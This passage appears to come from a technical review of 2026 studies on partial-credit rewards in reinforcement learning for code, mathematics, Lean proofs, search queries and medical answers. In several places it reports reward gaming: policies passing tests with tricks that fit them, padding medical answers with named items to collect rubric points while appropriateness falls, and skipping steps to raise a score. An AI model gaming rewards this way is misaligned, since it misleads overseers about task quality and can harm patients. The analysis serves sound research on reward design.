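Programming allows a cleaner comparison because a developer can run a program on a set of tests and reward either a full pass or the share of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 competition-style problems and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the other rollouts' rewards and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

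| Model and method | Solved in one attempt (%), binary | Share of tests | Solved within 16 attempts (%), binary | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first set-up, the share-of-tests reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies partial credit when full passes are rare.

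By the end, partial credit had gained at most 0.3 points on single attempts and lost 1.7 to 2.3 points on 16 attempts. The paper reports no repeat runs. In the first set-up, the binary-trained model solved 15 test problems that the partial-credit model missed, and missed 8 that the partial-credit model solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The losses in all four set-ups are stronger evidence together, although the set-ups share a test set.

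The share-of-tests reward provided a richer signal. Among groups whose rewards varied, 77.5% had at least three different values. To test whether this signal helped the model reach full solutions, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no rollout in the group passed every test. For each problem, they made one small update and measured how it changed the probability the model gave to a correct program written by DeepSeek-R1. On average the probability barely changed, because some rollouts raised it and others lowered it. This is suggestive, but the update could have made some other correct program more likely, and the test would have missed that.

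They then used DeepSeek-R1 to compare the failed programs with the correct one and label them. A program was helpful if it was close to the correct one and needed only a small repair, and harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to fit the tests. Of the 318 groups with both kinds, 116 (36.5%) had a harmful program that passed more tests than any helpful one. In one of these problems, each entry of a grid must be replaced by the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied all the entries and then divided passed 84% of the tests before its huge numbers made it too slow. Another program took a better approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests.

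In 57% of the 392 groups, training would have made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figure was 22 to 27%. The conflict occurs in both cases, but its frequency depends heavily on how helpfulness is judged.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) also argues against counting every test equally and gives harder tests more weight. When Li and colleagues tried their own difficulty weights, the model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% within 16 attempts, slightly worse than with equal weights.

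The share of tests passed has many levels, but it measures only what the program outputs, so it is better understood as a finer outcome label than as a grade for the solution. The slow program resembles the flawed positive D, and the program with the logical error resembles the near miss B. A marker who read the code could have ranked the two programs in the opposite order.

### Credit for intermediate results

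Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give credit for the intermediate results that a solution reaches. They take one reference solution per problem and list its main results, ending with the answer. A checker, usually a language model, reads a rollout in segments and counts how many of these results it has reached so far. If the count is $\phi_t$ after segment $t$, that segment's reward is

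$$r_t=\phi_t-\phi_{t-1}.$$

For 16/64 + 1/3, the list of results might be 1/4, then 3/12 + 4/12, then 7/12. The near miss, B, reaches two of the three results, and the hopeless attempt, C, reaches none.

A solution that reaches the right answer by a different route might miss some of the listed results, and so score less than a failed attempt that reached most of them. Fu and colleagues avoid this by counting a result as reached once the rollout has reached everything that depends on it, so the right answer earns full credit by any route. The solution that uses a denominator of 192 therefore gets full credit, but so does D. Progressive point matching gives near misses partial credit, but it still gives flawed positives full credit, as the outcome label does.

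Fu and colleagues prove that this reward has the same best policies as the outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer every time. This is because the segment rewards add up to the final count, and only a rollout that reaches the answer can get the maximum. If no policy always reaches the answer, the reward can favour one that never does. Suppose a problem has four listed results, including the answer. One policy reaches all four half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 2. Another always reaches three results but never the answer, for an average of 3. A policy that solved the problem every time would score 4 and beat both.

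An older method, potential-based reward shaping, doesn't need this condition because it takes back the partial credit when an attempt fails. Fu and colleagues don't remove it, in order to reward progress on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

The share of tests passed meets the same condition, because only a fully correct program can earn the maximum. The half credit that traps a policy in the analysis by Shang and colleagues also meets it. The guarantee concerns only the best policy, not whether training will find it or how long that will take.

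The argument that partial credit speeds up learning is that it makes each update less noisy. Suppose a rollout must reach $n$ results, each with probability $q$ once it has reached the earlier ones it needs. The ratio of signal to noise in each update is of order $q^{n/2}$ with an outcome reward, and of order $n^{-1/2}$ with a reward for the whole rollout equal to the share of results it reaches. If $q$ is 0.8, going from 10 results to 40 divides the ratio by about 28 with the outcome reward, but only by 2 with partial credit. Rewarding each segment separately can improve the ratio further.

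Fu and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on artificial word problems of adjustable length. The last row of the table uses a judge that checks whether each segment is logically consistent, but not whether it makes progress.

| Share of problems solved (%) | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
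| Point matching, one reward per rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Point matching, one reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |
| Reward for consistent steps | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Rewarding each segment did slightly worse than rewarding the outcome on the shortest problems, but much better on the longer ones. Rewarding consistent steps did badly at every length, perhaps because a step can be valid without helping to solve the problem.

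The gains were smaller on real mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the policy trained by point matching scored lower than the one trained with the outcome reward on AIME 2025 (53.5% versus 56.0%) but higher on HMMT, another 2025 competition (37.9% versus 35.4%). With eight attempts, it scored higher on both, by 2.1 and 4.2 points. The share-of-tests reward, by contrast, had done relatively worse when models got more attempts.

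The most direct evidence that partial credit can lead to full solutions comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had never solved in 16 attempts. Its success rate was zero with the initial limit of 4,000 tokens, so at first only intermediate results could earn a reward. When they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, the model solved more problems than one trained with the best rival method, which starts each attempt from part of a reference solution. It also matched or beat a model that was trained by point matching with a limit of 8,000 tokens and had learned to guess the answer early.

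The theorem doesn't explain this success, because it doesn't cover cases where the token limit makes a full solution impossible or encourages guessing, and Fu and colleagues place their mathematics experiments among those cases. The reference solutions also came from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the improvement over an ordinary outcome reward may come from the information in those solutions.

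### Step rewards in Lean

Lean checks each step of a proof automatically, so no judge model or reference solution is needed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these checks as rewards. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. If the proof succeeds, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. Training subtracts the group's success rate from each reward and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

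Even a sound tactic in a failed proof gets a small penalty. This seems sensible, because Lean accepts tactics that are valid but useless, and a positive reward would encourage a policy to add them. If every proof in a group fails, the outcome advantages are all zero, and the tactic rewards push the policy away from faulty tactics twice as hard as from sound ones. If a quarter of the proofs succeed, the combined advantages at the first token are −0.88 for a sound tactic in a failed proof and −0.93 for a faulty one, so the two are penalized almost equally.

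The table shows the results for STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two sets of theorems.

| Proved within 64 attempts (%) | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

Tactic rewards helped on MiniF2F only when combined with the outcome reward. On ProofNet, the combination scored 1.2 points higher than the outcome reward alone with 32 attempts, but made no difference with 64.

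Kim and Yun's own test does not clearly support their claim that separate penalties for sound and faulty tactics are essential. With a single penalty for both, accuracy on ProofNet fell by about a point. On MiniF2F it rose by 0.6 points with 32 attempts and fell by 0.5 with 64. The reported standard deviations are as large as 0.8. The rule that everything after the first error counts as faulty has slightly better support, since dropping it lowered all four scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

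### Rewards that are easy to earn

A reward can give a signal in many more groups without helping the model learn anything useful. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small Qwen model to rewrite questions as search queries. They compared a binary reward for finding the answer with a dense reward, which could take many values depending on how high the search engine ranked passages containing the answer and how many of the question's words the query kept.

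| Reward | Groups with a signal (%) | Answer in the top three results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, original question unchanged | – | 71.9 |
| Binary | 6.5 | 68.0 |
| Dense | 41.4 | 71.9 |
| Dense, with expert criteria | 44.6 | 74.0 |

The dense reward gave a signal in six times as many groups as the binary reward and beat it by 4 points, but the resulting queries worked no better than the original questions. The policy may have learned to change the questions as little as possible, since the reward is higher for queries that keep the original wording.

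To do better, Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a query preserves what the user wants to know, and had a language model score the queries on them. Adding these scores hardly changed the number of groups with a signal but improved the results by 2 points. The gain may be due to the experts' criteria, but the experiment didn't test whether having any language model read the queries would have been enough. The experiment also differs from training on very hard problems. All rollouts failed in only about 18% of its groups, so every rollout probably succeeded in most of the groups that had no signal under the binary reward.

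Training on expert criteria can also make answers worse if meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where unrequested advice could make up for a missed medical decision, training raised the share of rubric points from 26.6% to 32.1% but lowered the appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps.

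The problem was visible in the reward before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The harm came from letting easy criteria compensate for a critical one, not from partial credit itself. Appropriateness recovered to 34.9 when each group of related criteria counted only as a whole, with the wording unchanged. It reached 36.8 with rewritten groups, and allowing four levels of credit within each group made almost no difference, at 36.3. Putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group gave a similar 36.9, but about two thirds of the rollout groups then had identical rewards, and the policy earned fewer rubric points. No version got back to the untrained model's 54.1. These scores came from a language model, not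 clinicians.

The same doubt applies to the heart questions, because Ahmadi and colleagues also measured success by rubric criteria and their best policies probably wrote longer answers. A clinician reviewed 56 answers from one of these policies and found 61% acceptable and one answer unsafe. They didn't review the untrained model's answers, so we can't tell from the review whether training made the answers better or worse.

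### What partial credit should reward

Fine gradations in the reward seem to matter little. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle requests to an online shop. They made one update with each reward, using the same rollouts. A binary reward lowered the average score on new requests from 0.522 to 0.484 and left the model worse in four of five runs. A reward for the share of correct changes to the shop's database raised the score to 0.563, and rounding that reward to three levels still gave 0.560. The score gives partial credit, which may favour the graded rewards, but the graded policy also completed 5.2 percentage points more requests than the binary one. One update doesn't show how longer training would turn out, and the share-of-tests reward also looked good early on.

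Where the credit went mattered more. An exchange takes five to eight actions, most of which look up the customer, the order and the replacement, and only the last changes the database. When Zhou and colleagues concentrated the credit on actions that visibly changed the database, the score fell to 0.510, about the same as when they concentrated it on random actions. In their simulations, concentrating credit became worthwhile only once the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps. Lean can check every step, and a reference solution can reveal intermediate results that a check of the final state would miss. This may be why step rewards helped in those settings but not in the shop.

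The results favour giving credit for something a full solution needs, provided the policy can't easily earn that credit another way. The intermediate results of a reference solution often qualify. A passed test doesn't qualify if a program that is far too slow can pass it, and a medical term dropped into an answer doesn't qualify either. The problem-specific schemes behind the Rubric Reward Model fit this description fairly well, and the policy trained with them found more right answers than its control. In the *FAPO* experiments, a reward for the proportion of steps before the first error didn't fit it, because the policy could raise its score by leaving steps out.

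A full solution should also earn the highest reward, but this requirement is weak because even the share of tests passed meets it. Results with tactic rewards in Lean suggest that some credit should depend on the outcome alone. Once the policy finds full solutions regularly, a developer may do better to drop the partial credit. When Li and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the other 512, the model solved 57.8% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 55.6% for partial credit throughout. The binary reward alone reached 57.6%, so the early partial credit made little difference.

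A developer can test a partial-credit scheme before training on it by checking whether its scores rise with how often the policy can finish from a partial solution. Fu and colleagues gave the policy longer and longer openings of a reference solution and measured its success rate from each one. The rank correlation between score and success rate was 0.856 with the judge instructions they chose, compared with 0.768 with an ordinary rubric prompt.
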